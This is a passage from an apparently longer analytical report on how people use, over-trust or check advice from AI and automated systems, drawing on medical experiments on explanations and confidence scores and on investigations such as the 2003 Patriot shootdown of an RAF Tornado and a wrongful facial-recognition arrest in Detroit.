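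One possible explanation is that people who know a subject well can tell when the AI is wrong, while people who know less cannot judge a system that is better than they are. The eardrum results in the table give this some support. But the meta-analysis cannot establish it, because it compares separate experiments, and the tasks on which people beat the AI may differ from the others in other ways. For example, people may have information that the AI lacks.

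The average also covers very different tasks, and most of the experiments predate the widespread use of language models. *Augmentation or erosion?* finds that AI has made clinicians better at detecting specific things in images, including in large screening trials. For open-ended diagnosis, it found only one randomised trial comparing physicians with and without a language model, Goh and colleagues' 2024 trial.

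A team that performs worse than the AI alone may still be useful. A hospital that will not let software decide by itself needs to know whether its clinicians do better with the AI than without it.

### When help pays on average

Suppose right advice raises people's accuracy by *g* percentage points and wrong advice lowers it by *h*. If the AI is right in a share *p* of cases, the average change in accuracy is

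*pg* − (1 − *p*)*h*

This is positive, meaning the AI helps on average, when

*p* > *h* / (*g* + *h*)

The rule compares a team with unaided people, whereas the earlier formula for a team's error rate allowed a comparison with the machine alone.

In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) asked 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers to look for abnormalities in X-rays of arms and hands. Radiographers take X-rays and often make a first assessment of them. The AI had done well in the laboratory but was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations in the study. Participants answered first without help, then after seeing a heat map of the areas that influenced the AI, and finally after seeing the AI's verdict and its confidence.

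The study defines each change as accuracy after all the AI feedback minus accuracy before any of it, in percentage points. Right feedback raised accuracy by 13.4 points and wrong feedback lowered it by 4.8. The break-even point is therefore 4.8 / (13.4 + 4.8), or about 26%. Students gained 13.0 points from right feedback but lost 9.6 from wrong feedback, so their break-even point is 42%.

The eardrum figures allow the same calculation:

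| Study and group | Gain from right advice (*g*) | Loss from wrong advice (*h*) | Break-even point | AI right in the study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rainey and colleagues: everyone | 13.4 | 4.8 | 26% | 57% |
| Student radiographers | 13.0 | 9.6 | 42% | 57% |
| Qualified radiographers | 14.7 | 4.3 | 23% | 57% |
| Hedman and colleagues: everyone | 16 | 16 | 50% | 86% |
| Medical students | 14 | 18 | 56% | 86% |
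| Physicians with 11 years or more | 16 | 20 | 56% | 86% |

In every row, the AI was right often enough to help on average, even in the radiography study, where it was right not much more than half the time. In that study, the AI happened to be right where people most needed help. Without it, participants scored 49% on the examinations the AI got right and 62% on those it got wrong. The 49% score may be low partly because many participants viewed the X-rays on phones. In the eardrum study, by contrast, the AI's errors were on the photographs that people also found hardest.

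The break-even point of 26% is also uncertain, because the fall in accuracy after wrong feedback was not statistically significant and was based on only nine examinations. If the true fall were twice as large, the break-even point would rise to about 42%. The figure would not apply to a much more accurate AI either, because *h* will grow if people check less as a system improves.

### Why experts can have more to lose

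Expertise affects *g* and *h* in two ways. It makes people less likely to accept wrong advice, but it also makes them more likely to be right without help. Wrong advice about photographs of eardrums lowered medical students' accuracy by 18 percentage points, from 35%, and the most experienced physicians' accuracy by 20 points, from 56%. The students therefore lost about half of their accuracy, and the physicians about a third.

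An invented example shows how this can matter. A beginner who is right half the time always follows the AI. Right advice adds 50 points to the beginner's accuracy and wrong advice removes 50, so the advice must be right 50% of the time to break even. An expert who is right 80% of the time follows 60% of right advice when their own answer would have been wrong, and 40% of wrong advice when it would have been right. Right advice then adds 12 points (0.60 × 20) and wrong advice removes 32 (0.40 × 80), so the advice must be right about 73% of the time to break even.

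With an AI that is right 60% of the time, the beginner's accuracy rises from 50% to 60%, while the expert's falls from 80% to 74.4%, even though the expert resists bad advice much better than the beginner. The expert would do best to ignore the AI, but that requires knowing how accurate it is.

If someone always follows the AI, the break-even point equals that person's own accuracy, provided the person does equally well on the cases the AI gets right and the cases it gets wrong. Copying the AI improves accuracy only if the AI is right more often than the person.

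### What the average hides

The break-even rule treats every error as equally bad. If an error caused by wrong advice does *k* times as much harm as right advice prevents by correcting an error, the condition becomes

*p* > *kh* / (*g* + *kh*)

With the radiography figures and *k* = 10, the break-even point rises from 26% to 78%, which that AI did not reach. Its help would have stopped being worthwhile once the errors it caused were about 3.7 times as harmful as those it prevented, or 1.8 times for students.

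With the AI, the students' overall accuracy rose by 4.4 points. Their accuracy rose by 10.1 points on healthy bones but fell by 3.4 points on abnormal ones. Qualified radiographers gained 16.4 points on abnormal bones and 0.7 on healthy ones. A department that looked only at overall accuracy would have seen both groups improve and missed the students' decline on abnormal bones.

When an AI is very accurate, a gain in overall accuracy can hide more of the harm from its wrong advice. Suppose the night nurse's dashboard is right for 99% of 10,000 patients. Right ratings raise nurses' accuracy by 2 percentage points, and wrong ratings lower it by 40. Nurses then make 198 more correct decisions on the patients with right ratings and 40 fewer on the others, a net gain of 158. But if most of the 198 only avoid an unnecessary call to a doctor, while the 40 are missed deteriorations, the ward has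 probably become more dangerous.

A trial of 300 patients could easily miss this. About three patients would have wrong ratings, and nurses would make about one additional error because of them. The trial would probably report a small improvement with no sign of serious harm. Researchers who plant extra errors can measure the harm, but they then have to calculate how large it would be at the true error rate. They also need to know which patients the errors affect, because 40 errors spread across a hospital are different from 40 among patients with the same condition.

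### Knowing the subject and knowing the machine

Most of these experiments compare people with different levels of medical knowledge. They provide much less evidence about people who know where a particular AI fails. The participants in the eardrum study received no information about the AI, and none of the clinicians in the autism study knew the software beforehand. Their expertise could help them judge a case, but it gave them no reason to distrust one of the AI's suggestions more than another.

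The physicians in Qazi and colleagues' study had received 20 hours of AI-literacy training and still did worse when the advice was flawed. A doctor can know that language models make plausible mistakes without recognizing that a particular suggestion is one.

The radiography study points to the same limit. On a scale from 0 to 5, students' average trust in AI fell from 4.1 at the start to 3.4 at the end, and qualified radiographers' from 3.9 to 3.2. Rainey and colleagues suggest that users had noticed the AI could be wrong. A general drop in trust may just lead people to reject more advice, good and bad alike. Rainey and colleagues also recommend showing clinicians examples of the AI's errors, which seems most useful when the errors follow a pattern people can learn.

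Knowing a pattern in the errors can greatly reduce the checking needed. Suppose the earlier figures for slow trends applied instead to patients on beta-blockers, drugs that slow the heart and so can hide a warning sign. The dashboard would mislabel half of these patients, who make up 4% of the ward, but only 3% of everyone else. A nurse who knew this could reach about 40% of the wrong labels by checking four charts in every hundred, but would have to check about 40 chosen at random to reach as many if she knew only that the dashboard was wrong about 5% of the time.

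The nurse would still need clinical knowledge to recognise deterioration in those four charts. An inexperienced nurse might open the right chart and misread it, while an experienced one who had never heard of the dashboard's weakness might never open it. Both would have missed the patient, but the first needs clinical training and the second needs the dashboard's test results.

To measure how much each kind of knowledge protects people, researchers would need to recruit both beginners and experts and tell a random half of each group where the AI tends to fail. None of the clinical experiments described here did this. A hospital that relies on experienced staff to catch an AI's errors has real but incomplete protection, and it may be withholding information that would make their experience more useful.

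## Experiments on explanations and confidence displays

If a dashboard showed the reasons for each rating, a nurse might be able to catch a wrong rating on the spot because the reasons looked wrong, even without knowing in advance where the dashboard tends to fail. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the U.S. Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make the logic of medical AI as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it.

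To test whether explanations work as a safeguard, researchers give some people the machine's advice alone and others the same advice with an explanation. If the safeguard works, people who see explanations should reject more of the wrong advice without rejecting more of the right advice. An experiment cannot show this if the machine is never wrong. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, participants saw only correct advice, so an explanation that only made people more likely to agree with the machine would have looked like a success.

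### Arguments for right and wrong answers

Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tested explanations on paid online workers. Some classified 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews as mostly positive or mostly negative, and others answered 20 questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. About 100 people took part in each condition. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions. The researchers chose review examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people, which left room for each to correct the other.

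Everyone who had AI help saw its recommendation and a confidence score, and some also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation usually highlighted words that had led the AI to its answer, and one version also highlighted words that favoured the opposite answer. The researchers found no software that could explain the law-school answers sensibly, so one of them wrote a short supporting argument for every option, including the wrong ones.

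On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone, 89% with the AI's recommendation and confidence score, and 88% when the AI also highlighted the words behind its answer. Explanations brought no significant average gain on the other tasks either. People who saw the reasons for the AI's answer were more accurate when the AI was right, but less accurate on both the beer reviews and the law-school questions when it was wrong.

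On the book reviews, however, explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people could easily spot most of the AI's mistakes on those reviews, so participants learned to discount its advice. They could learn this because they found out after each review whether they had been right, feedback that a nurse often doesn't get.

Of the three tasks, the law-school task is the most similar to how language models give advice now. A language model can write a competent argument for a wrong answer in seconds, much as the researcher did by hand. Such an argument helps the reader detect an error only if it tends to look worse when the answer is wrong. Suppose 5% of a system's answers are wrong, and its explanation looks weak for 60% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones. An answer with a weak-looking explanation then has a 24% chance of being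 wrong, so it is well worth checking. But if explanations look weak 10% of the time whether the answer is right or wrong, the chance stays at 5%, though the reader may well feel better informed.

On the law-school questions, 63% to 66% of participants shown the most popular kinds of explanation rated the AI's help as useful, compared with 45% of those shown only a confidence score, but the explanations did not make their answers more accurate. Hospitals that choose software by asking staff which explanations they prefer could therefore choose badly. Some of the research has the same problem. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, gives its highest marks for rigour to an experiment that compared three kinds of explanation by people's understanding, trust and satisfaction, none of which measures how many of the AI's errors people catch.

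The results for beer reviews and law-school questions suggest that the night nurse might have been even more likely to accept the wrong rating if the dashboard had given reasons for it.

### Heat maps from a biased model

Doctors might use explanations better than online workers judging beer reviews, who have little expertise to apply. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The clinicians read about patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. They judged two cases without AI predictions, three with predictions from a standard AI model, and three with predictions from a deliberately biased model. About half of the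 clinicians also saw heat maps showing which areas of the X-ray had most influenced the prediction.

One biased model gave patients aged 80 or over a high likelihood of pneumonia. Its heat map highlighted signs of age unrelated to pneumonia, such as low bone density, so anyone who could interpret the map could see the fault.

| Advice | Change in accuracy without heat map | Change in accuracy with heat map |
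|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The clinicians' accuracy without AI was 73.0%. Heat maps reduced the harm from the biased model by about two percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The confidence interval runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so heat maps could have undone more than half of the harm. Even with a 7.2-point improvement, the clinicians would have been less accurate with the biased model than without AI.

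Sarah Jabbour, who led the study, told the University of Michigan that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. A heat map shows which parts of an image influenced the model, but not why. A doctor who sees bright patches over the spine might conclude that the model is broken, that it has found something subtle, or that these maps always look a bit odd. To decide between these, the doctor needs to know how such models fail, which medical training does not usually cover.

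So the system remained opaque to the clinicians even with the heat maps. If a hospital installs heat maps without teaching staff to read them, the software's opacity becomes a training problem, and blaming a doctor for ignoring a heat map overlooks that problem.

Heat maps may also add little when the AI is mostly right. The imaging review describes 35 neurosurgeons who read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% with AI predictions, and 88.5% with predictions and a heat map of the areas that influenced them. The gain from adding the map was not significant. The neurosurgeons always saw the map last, so even that gain might have come from a third look at the scan.

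### Nurses and the red bar

The night nurse's dashboard has a close relative in an experiment that Morey and colleagues published in the journal *npj Digital Medicine* in June 2025. They recruited 450 nursing students, most of them undergraduates, and 12 licensed nurses for a simulation of remote patient monitoring. Each participant assessed ten patients, whose records came from real intensive-care cases. The screen always showed the patient's demographic details, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI's contribution took one of four forms:

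- no AI assistance
- a *prediction*, given as the percentage chance that the patient would need emergency attention
- *annotations*, which highlighted data relevant to the patient's condition
- both the prediction and the annotations.

Participants rated their concern about each patient from 0 to 10. Good performance meant high concern for patients who went on to have an emergency and low concern for those who did not. Compared with having no AI, participants performed 53% to 67% better with the most correct predictions and 96% to 120% worse with the most misleading ones.

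These percentages compare ratings, so "120% worse" doesn't mean that every nurse misjudged the patient. Morey and colleagues give no formula in their article for general readers, and the figure could be calculated in two ways. Suppose a nurse without AI rates an emergency patient at 8. If performance is measured by the distance above the midpoint of 5, a 120% decline takes the nurse's score from 3 to −0.6, for a rating of 4.4. The nurse now thinks the patient is probably fine. If performance is instead measured by the distance from a perfect 10, a 120% decline increases that distance from 2 to 4.4, for a rating of 5.6. The nurse is then less worried but still somewhat concerned. Morey and colleagues report that nurses consistently mistook emergencies for non-emergencies and the reverse, which fits the first calculation better.

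The algorithm struggled with cases that nurses without AI handled easily, but its misleading predictions led nurses to misjudge patients they would otherwise have judged well. Anyone who had tested the nurses and the algorithm separately would have expected the nurses to correct its errors.

Adding annotations to the prediction made no significant difference. According to Ohio State University, this was true even when the highlighted data did not support the prediction. The screen showed the prediction as a solid red bar, and Rayo said that it "swept everything else away". The bar may have been too prominent, or nurses may have assumed that the algorithm had already taken the highlighted data into account and seen little reason to weigh the data again. A less prominent display would help only if the first explanation is right.

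Annotations that pointed to relevant data without giving a prediction had effects in the same directions as predictions, but weaker ones. Leaving out the prediction would therefore reduce both the benefit and the harm.

The experiment matters for the analysis of opacity because the contrary evidence was on the screen. Many nurses would probably still have moved on if the night nurse's dashboard had highlighted the rising heart rate beside the words "low risk". However, the annotations pointed to facts about the patient and did not describe how the algorithm calculated its percentage. The experiment did not test disclosures about the algorithm itself, such as a note that "this rating ignores trends".

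Morey and colleagues also argue that the nurses were not lazy or deliberately handing the decision to the AI. Their follow-up analyses suggest that nurses could not reliably tell right predictions from wrong ones, and that the predictions changed how they thought about the patient. If so, "complacency" would be the wrong label for most of these errors. This explanation is less secure than the ratings themselves because it is an inference about what the nurses were thinking.

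Twelve licensed nurses are too few to show much about how experience affects these results. The participants also did not have to deal with the alarms of a busy ward. In one respect this makes the results more worrying, because the harm occurred without the distractions that caused so many missed failures in the flight simulations.

### Joint activity testing

The nursing experiment is an example of *joint activity testing*, a method that Morey and colleagues began developing in 2020. The tester chooses cases that vary in how much they challenge the team, has people work through them with and without the machine, and plots performance against the level of challenge. In the nursing experiment, that level depended largely on the quality of the AI's predictions. Two systems with the same average performance can produce very different graphs. Performance with one might decline gradually as its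 advice gets worse, while performance with the other, which engineers call *brittle*, stays high up to a point and then drops sharply.

The researchers reject a single average partly because it depends on which cases the tester happened to include. The nursing results make this easy to see. As a rough illustration, take the midpoints of the two ranges, a 60% gain and a 108% loss, and treat every prediction as belonging to one extreme or the other:

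| Share of predictions that mislead | Average change in performance |
|---|---|
| 50% | −24% |
| 10% | +43% |
| 1% | +58% |

The nurses behave identically in all three rows. Hospital managers who saw only the last figure might conclude that their staff cope well with the AI, even though nurses given a misleading prediction do as badly as in the first row.

To decide whether to switch the system on, a hospital needs some kind of average across situations, weighted by how often each one arises and how much harm it does. The graph shows what people will do when the advice is bad, which the calculation also requires, but it doesn't provide the weights.

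Morey and Rayo say in *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)* that they designed the method to help people anticipate untested situations. This is its most ambitious aim and the hardest to verify. Extrapolating from tested cases assumes that the next failure will be a more severe version of earlier ones, but it could be a new kind of failure. Ohio State University's *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)*, which promotes the method to industry, lists prediction beyond test conditions as a benefit but gives no data on how accurate such predictions have been.

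Morey and colleagues accept that the tests are slower, more expensive and harder to run than automated tests of an algorithm. They also warn against treating the results as a list of faults to patch, because every set of tests will miss some faults and a patch can introduce new ones. They recommend that developers put more effort into helping people recognise and recover from unexpected failures.

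### What a confidence score adds

A confidence score can show a user which outputs to check, even though it does not reveal the system's reasoning. In the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, the AI made eight errors in each set of 50 reviews, and seven of them were among the 25 recommendations with the lowest confidence. Someone who carefully checked only those 25 would have had a chance to catch all seven, with half the work of checking all 50.

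That depends on the score being *calibrated*, meaning that the system is right about 90% of the time when it reports 90% confidence. The language model in the experiment was badly calibrated at first, as neural networks often are, and the researchers had to correct its scores using separate data. A hospital whose patients differ from those in the developer's data may need to repeat the correction.

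Users also have to decide what counts as a low score. About a quarter of the participants who mentioned using the scores described a cut-off below which they distrusted the AI. They chose these cut-offs themselves, mostly between 80% and 100%, though some went as low as 65%. In doing so, they were building a mental model of when the system fails, which confidence scores ought to encourage.

Bansal and colleagues designed an *adaptive* explanation that gave reasons for both answers when the AI's confidence was low and only for the answer it recommended when confidence was high. As intended, people agreed with low-confidence recommendations less often, but their accuracy did not improve significantly. Even in the low-confidence half of the reviews, 18 of the 25 recommendations were right, so people who disagreed more often without telling right recommendations from wrong ones would lose more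 correct answers than they gained.

The eighth error is more dangerous because the system made it with high confidence. A score of 95% beside a wrong answer discourages people from making the check that would have caught the error. The percentages in the nursing experiment could have the same effect. A forecast that a patient has a 5% chance of an emergency implies 95% confidence that there won't be one. If the algorithm has missed a slow trend, the percentage won't reflect it either. A confidence score thus makes the system less opaque about errors it can anticipate, but may increase people's over-reliance on the system when it makes other errors.

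It is hard to say how much of the benefit in these studies came from the confidence scores. Every participant who had AI help on the reviews saw one, so no group received only a recommendation. The radiographers Rainey and colleagues tested likewise saw the AI's verdict and its percentage confidence together.

A developer can show users how often the system has been wrong instead of scoring each output. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 people watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and fail on one, three or five of them. Participants could then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, and earned 50 cents if it produced the right diagram. Average bids were 27 cents after one failure, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five.

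People relied less on a tool that had failed more often, but the adjustment was small. If the tool kept the success rates people had just seen, a chance to use it would be worth 45, 35 and 25 cents on average. That is a drop of 20 cents, but bids fell by only six cents. Participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, so their chances of success may have differed from the rates they had seen, and some may have disliked gambling. Even so, a one-line statement of a system's error rate seems unlikely to produce the right amount of caution.

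Helping people judge their own performance more accurately may not be enough to help them cope with an AI's errors. Liu (2026) reanalysed five public experiments with 1,074 participants in total in the preprint *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*. In one experiment, a tutorial on logical reasoning made people's assessments of their own performance more accurate, but they did no better when the AI was wrong. Liu also cites a more encouraging study by Tatasciore and Loft (2025), who found that people used automation more accurately when it was more transparent, although feedback meant to correct their trust added little.

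### Deciding before seeing the advice

All the explanations in the review and law-school tasks came with the AI's answer already on the screen. Bansal and colleagues suspect that this made independent thought almost impossible, because people tend to stay close to the first answer they see, which psychologists call *anchoring*. They suggest showing the AI's answer only after users have given their own. A quarter of the participants whose accounts they analysed said they already made up their own minds before checking with the AI. This was more common on the law-school questions, where the AI's advice appeared in a separate panel, though those questions also took longer and demanded more thought.

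Psychologists use the term *cognitive forcing* for design features that make people think before accepting advice. Liu cites a 2021 study by Buçinca and colleagues as evidence that such features can reduce over-reliance. Liu also cites a study by Nair and colleagues (2025), which found that misleading advice influenced people less when they had asked for help than when it arrived unrequested. When people have to ask for help, they get some time with the problem first, but someone who is confidently wrong may never ask.

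Wrong AI advice can still mislead people who have already committed to an answer. The Swedish doctors who judged photographs of eardrums answered every question before they saw any AI advice, and even the most experienced gave up nearly half of their correct answers when the advice was wrong. The radiographers also answered first. Neither experiment had a comparison group that saw the advice immediately, so the doctors and radiographers might have done even worse if they had not answered first.

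In an art-judgement experiment that Liu reanalysed, the participants who best resisted misleading advice tended to do worse when the advice was right. A design that reduces over-reliance by making people defend their first answer could therefore increase under-reliance, and a test that included only wrong advice would not detect that increase.

Recording a first judgement also helps investigators. Liu proposes comparing people's accuracy before and after advice on the cases where the AI was wrong. In the eardrum study, accuracy on those cases fell from 41% to 25%. Since 59% of the answers were already wrong before the AI gave any advice, its net effect was to add 16 percentage points to the error rate. The remaining errors came from the difficulty of the photographs and the limits of the doctors' knowledge. A reviewer who saw only the final answers, 75% of which were wrong, might blame the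 AI for all the errors.

If the night nurse had recorded a level of concern before seeing the dashboard's label, the hospital would know whether the label changed the nurse's mind or the nurse had missed the trend independently. Requiring this for every patient would take a lot of nurses' time, and the ward bought the dashboard so that they would not have to assess everyone in detail. A hospital could instead require a first judgement for a random sample of patients, or only for decisions that are hard to reverse.

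### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

People do not necessarily use an AI's explanations to check its reasoning. Bansal and colleagues analysed accounts from participants who saw explanations on the review and law-school tasks. Among them, 29 said they used the explanations to skim the text faster, and only 17 said they used them to check the AI's reasoning. Checking was particularly rare on the law-school questions. The researchers suggest that this is because it was more work, since readers more or less have to solve a logic puzzle to tell whether an argument about it is sound.

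An explanation is most useful when checking it takes much less effort than redoing the task. Suppose a system recommends a drug dose "based on a weight of 40 kg". A nurse standing beside a large adult can see at once that the weight is wrong. Suppose also that recalculating a dose takes two minutes and catches 95% of errors, while comparing the stated weight with the patient takes ten seconds and catches 60%. Nurses would then catch more than seven times as many errors per hour of checking by comparing weights, and a busy nurse is much more likely to do this than to recalculate.

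The quick check works because the explanation includes a weight that the nurse can compare with a source outside the system. It doesn't catch errors in the formula, which would turn a correct weight into a wrong dose with no sign on the screen. If a language model wrote the explanation, the stated weight might also differ from the one used to calculate the dose. Software that copies the weight directly from the calculation would avoid this problem.

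Linked sources can also make checking easier when reading the relevant passage is quicker than researching the question. They help less when the evidence takes skill to read, as with the chest X-rays, where many clinicians accepted the wrong advice even with a card describing what to look for.

Explanations may do more good before a system is used on the ward. Bansal and colleagues point to the pneumonia model in which doctors could see that asthma lowered a patient's predicted risk of death. A doctor needed to notice this fault only once, in a general description of the model, with time to think and colleagues to ask, whereas a nurse at three in the morning would have had to notice it in a single patient's rating.

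Reviewers can therefore reasonably name opacity as a cause of an error only if they identify a particular piece of missing information and show that the user had the time and knowledge to check the system's output with it. For the night nurse, a small heart-rate graph beside the label, with a note that the rating ignored trends, would be a good candidate.

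## Investigations of accidents and near misses

Accident investigators start with an unplanned failure and work backwards from the surviving evidence, whereas experimenters decide when a machine will fail and know the right answer in advance. But investigators can examine conditions that no laboratory reproduces, such as a police force's habits or a radio set that had not arrived when the shooting started.

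### A Tornado classified as a missile

Early on 23 March 2003, local time, a Royal Air Force (RAF) Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. A US Army Patriot battery, a ground unit that defends against incoming missiles, shot it down and killed both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the RAF's board of inquiry.

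The battery's crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. The Tornado had just begun its descent when the crew's radar showed a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, coming directly towards them. The battery sent the object an electronic challenge. Friendly aircraft carry equipment called IFF (identification friend or foe), which answers such challenges automatically, but no answer came. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired. The British board found that they had complied with their rules, which allowed them to fire in self-defence.

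The symbol was wrong because the Patriot computer used very broad criteria to classify objects. These included flight profile and the lack of an IFF reply, among other characteristics, and covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. A descending Tornado that sent no IFF reply met them. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

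The Tornado did not identify itself because its IFF had a fault, most likely in the power supply. Ground crew had tested the equipment before engine start and found it working, but the board had no firm evidence that it answered any challenge during the mission. The navigator checked the switches at the right times, but some power failures did not show in the cockpit, so the aircrew could not have known to follow the procedure for flying home with a broken IFF.

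The missing reply was therefore weaker evidence than it seemed. The computer already treated a missing reply as a sign of a hostile missile, so anyone who took it as confirmation of the computer's symbol would have counted the same evidence twice. A second type of IFF code, which all coalition aircraft used in Iraq, might have provided another check, but the battery had not loaded it. The board concluded that this made the accident more likely. However, the second code would not have helped if a power failure had shut down the aircraft's whole IFF system.

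Independent evidence existed elsewhere. The Tornado was following the published speed and height for its return, and other units had a wider picture of the airspace. But the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and the crew could reach their battalion headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery. The board considered that a wider picture would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft whose IFF was not working.

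Waiting would probably have helped too, since the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the US Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. This crew had completed their training, which focused on generic threats rather than on threats specific to Iraq or on recognising false alarms.

### Causes beyond the crew

Ivor Caplin (2004), a junior defence minister, told the British Parliament that no single cause was to blame. The board had listed eight contributory factors, none of which was simply an error by the battery's crew. Five concerned how Patriot batteries classified objects, decided to fire, trained, communicated and used IFF. The other three were the Tornado's faulty IFF, route and airspace planning, and misleading instructions to aircrew about flying without IFF.

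In the United States, a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Secretary of Defense, reviewed how Patriot had performed throughout the war. It counted three "friendly fire" incidents involving Patriot, in two of which batteries had fired at coalition aircraft and killed three people in all. The Defense Science Board (2005) identified three shortfalls:

- The main IFF system performed very poorly. It had also done so in many training exercises, and the task force was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.
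- Air-defence systems shared too little information, so a battery could be "very much alone" on the battlefield.
- Patriot's largely automatic way of operating suited heavy missile attacks. In this war, batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, which the task force described as a ratio of friendly to enemy of 4,000 to 1.

The ratio of friendly sorties to enemy missiles strongly affects how often a missile symbol is correct. Suppose a battery's computer mistakes one friendly sortie in 10,000 for an anti-radiation missile, and the enemy fires one real one during the war. Over 41,000 sorties, crews would see about four false symbols and one true one. The symbol would be correct only about 20% of the time, even though the computer had handled 99.99% of friendly sorties correctly. In a war with many missiles and few friendly aircraft, an identical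 symbol on the screen would nearly always be correct.

Neither investigation used HFACS, the four-tier scheme for coding accidents, so the classification below is one interpretation of their findings. The last column sorts the findings by three factors that, according to Cook and Woods in *Operating at the Sharp End*, shape what people do there: what they know, how they direct their attention, and which goals they have to balance.

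| Official finding | HFACS tier | Knowledge, attention or goals |
|---|---|---|
| The crew fired at a friendly aircraft, as their rules allowed | Unsafe act, if it was one | Knowledge: they lacked the facts that would have identified it |
| They had about a minute to decide | Precondition | Attention: little time to look for other evidence |
| Their communications equipment had not arrived | Precondition, with an organisational cause behind it | Knowledge: no wide picture of the airspace |
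| Training stressed speed and trust, and neglected false alarms | Organisational influence | Knowledge and goals |
| The rules did not reliably protect friendly aircraft | Organisational influence | Goals: defending the battery and sparing friendly aircraft |
| IFF had performed badly in exercises, and nobody had fixed it | Unsafe supervision: failure to correct a known problem | Knowledge: an unreliable source of identification |
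| The Tornado's IFF fault did not show in the cockpit | Precondition | Knowledge: the aircrew could not respond to it |

The first row is the hardest to fill in. An investigator could call the launch a decision error, but the crew's decision fit their rules, their training and the information they had. As in the night nurse's case, the category does not separate bad judgement from reasonable judgement based on bad information.

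A table also makes the findings look equally certain. The British board stated without qualification that an IFF reply would have prevented the classification and the launch. It was less sure that waiting or a wider picture would have helped, and used words such as "probably" and "more likely".

The recommended remedies also differed. The senior RAF commander who reviewed the findings recommended that every aircraft confirm its IFF with a controller after take-off, and that the cockpit warning respond to every type of IFF failure. The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control over what a battery did, supported by new software, displays and training.

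More control by itself would not have helped this crew much, because they already had the authority to hold fire. They had a minute to decide, and their only evidence was a symbol and a missing IFF reply. The task force also recommended repairing IFF and sharing more information between systems, which would have given the crew more evidence to judge by.

Caution could also be dangerous, because crews who hesitated over every symbol might have let a missile through. Patriot batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The task force counted eight of these engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success, and none of the missiles caused damage or loss of life.

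### A match treated as an identification

Detroit police arrested Robert Williams outside his home in January 2020 for a 2018 theft of watches from a shop, which he did not commit. Michigan State Police had run a still from the shop's security video through facial-recognition software, which returned the photograph from his old driving licence. A detective put that photograph in a line-up and showed the line-up to a security consultant who had seen the theft only on video, and she picked Williams. Police held him for about 30 hours, and prosecutors later dropped the case.

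A facial-recognition search compares a picture with a database and returns the faces that look most similar. If the culprit's photograph is not in the database, the search can still return plausible faces, all of them belonging to innocent people. Suppose a search covers ten million photographs, and the software wrongly matches one innocent person in a million. It will return about ten innocent people. If it also finds the culprit, each person returned has about a one in eleven chance of being the culprit, before police consider other evidence.

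The line-up added very little as a second, human check. The software had selected Williams because he resembled the man in the video, and the consultant had only the same video to compare him with. The problem with the Tornado's missing reply was similar, because in both cases the apparent confirmation came from the evidence that had produced the error.

The search result the police received carried a written notice that correctly described the match as an investigative lead, not a positive identification or grounds for arrest. Like the "Verify" prompt in Skitka's flight simulation, the notice did not prevent the error. It also did not specify what further evidence would be enough, which might have been more useful to a detective who had a promising name and a cooperative witness.

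The June 2024 settlement between Williams and the city was more specific. Detroit paid him $300,000 and agreed that its officers would not arrest anyone based solely on a facial-recognition result or a line-up that followed directly from one. They would also need independent evidence linking the suspect to the crime. This addressed the weakness in the line-up, because the additional evidence could not depend on the search. The city also agreed to train officers in the technology's limits and to audit earlier cases in which police had used it to obtain arrest warrants. However, the settlement was not a safety investigation, and no trial tested each side's account of why the checks failed.

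A British case shows the same confusion on a much larger scale. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes a testing company's software for detecting cheating in an English test for immigrants. The software looked for the same voice on several candidates' recordings, which would suggest that someone had sat the test for others. Two staff members had to agree with a flag before the company declared the result invalid. According to Hoffmann, the software flagged 97% of recordings over three years. Staff declared more than half of the flagged tests invalid, and the British government cancelled visas and began deportations.

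A flag that lands on 97% of people carries almost no information. Even if it caught every cheat, it would raise the probability that a flagged person had cheated by a relative 3% at most. If one candidate in ten cheated, that probability would rise from 10% to at most 10.3%. Staff who handled one recording at a time could easily miss how often the flag appeared, but a manager who looked at the monthly totals would have seen it. Hoffmann suggests that automation bias and anchoring influenced the reviewers, but notes that it is unclear whether they had any training in comparing voices. If they had none, a second reviewer would have been as poorly placed as the first to catch a mistake.

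### The chatbot and the Chinese ship

Lillis and Cohen's (2026) CNN article, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, describes a more recent error. In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated across the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The military began planning to intercept the ship.

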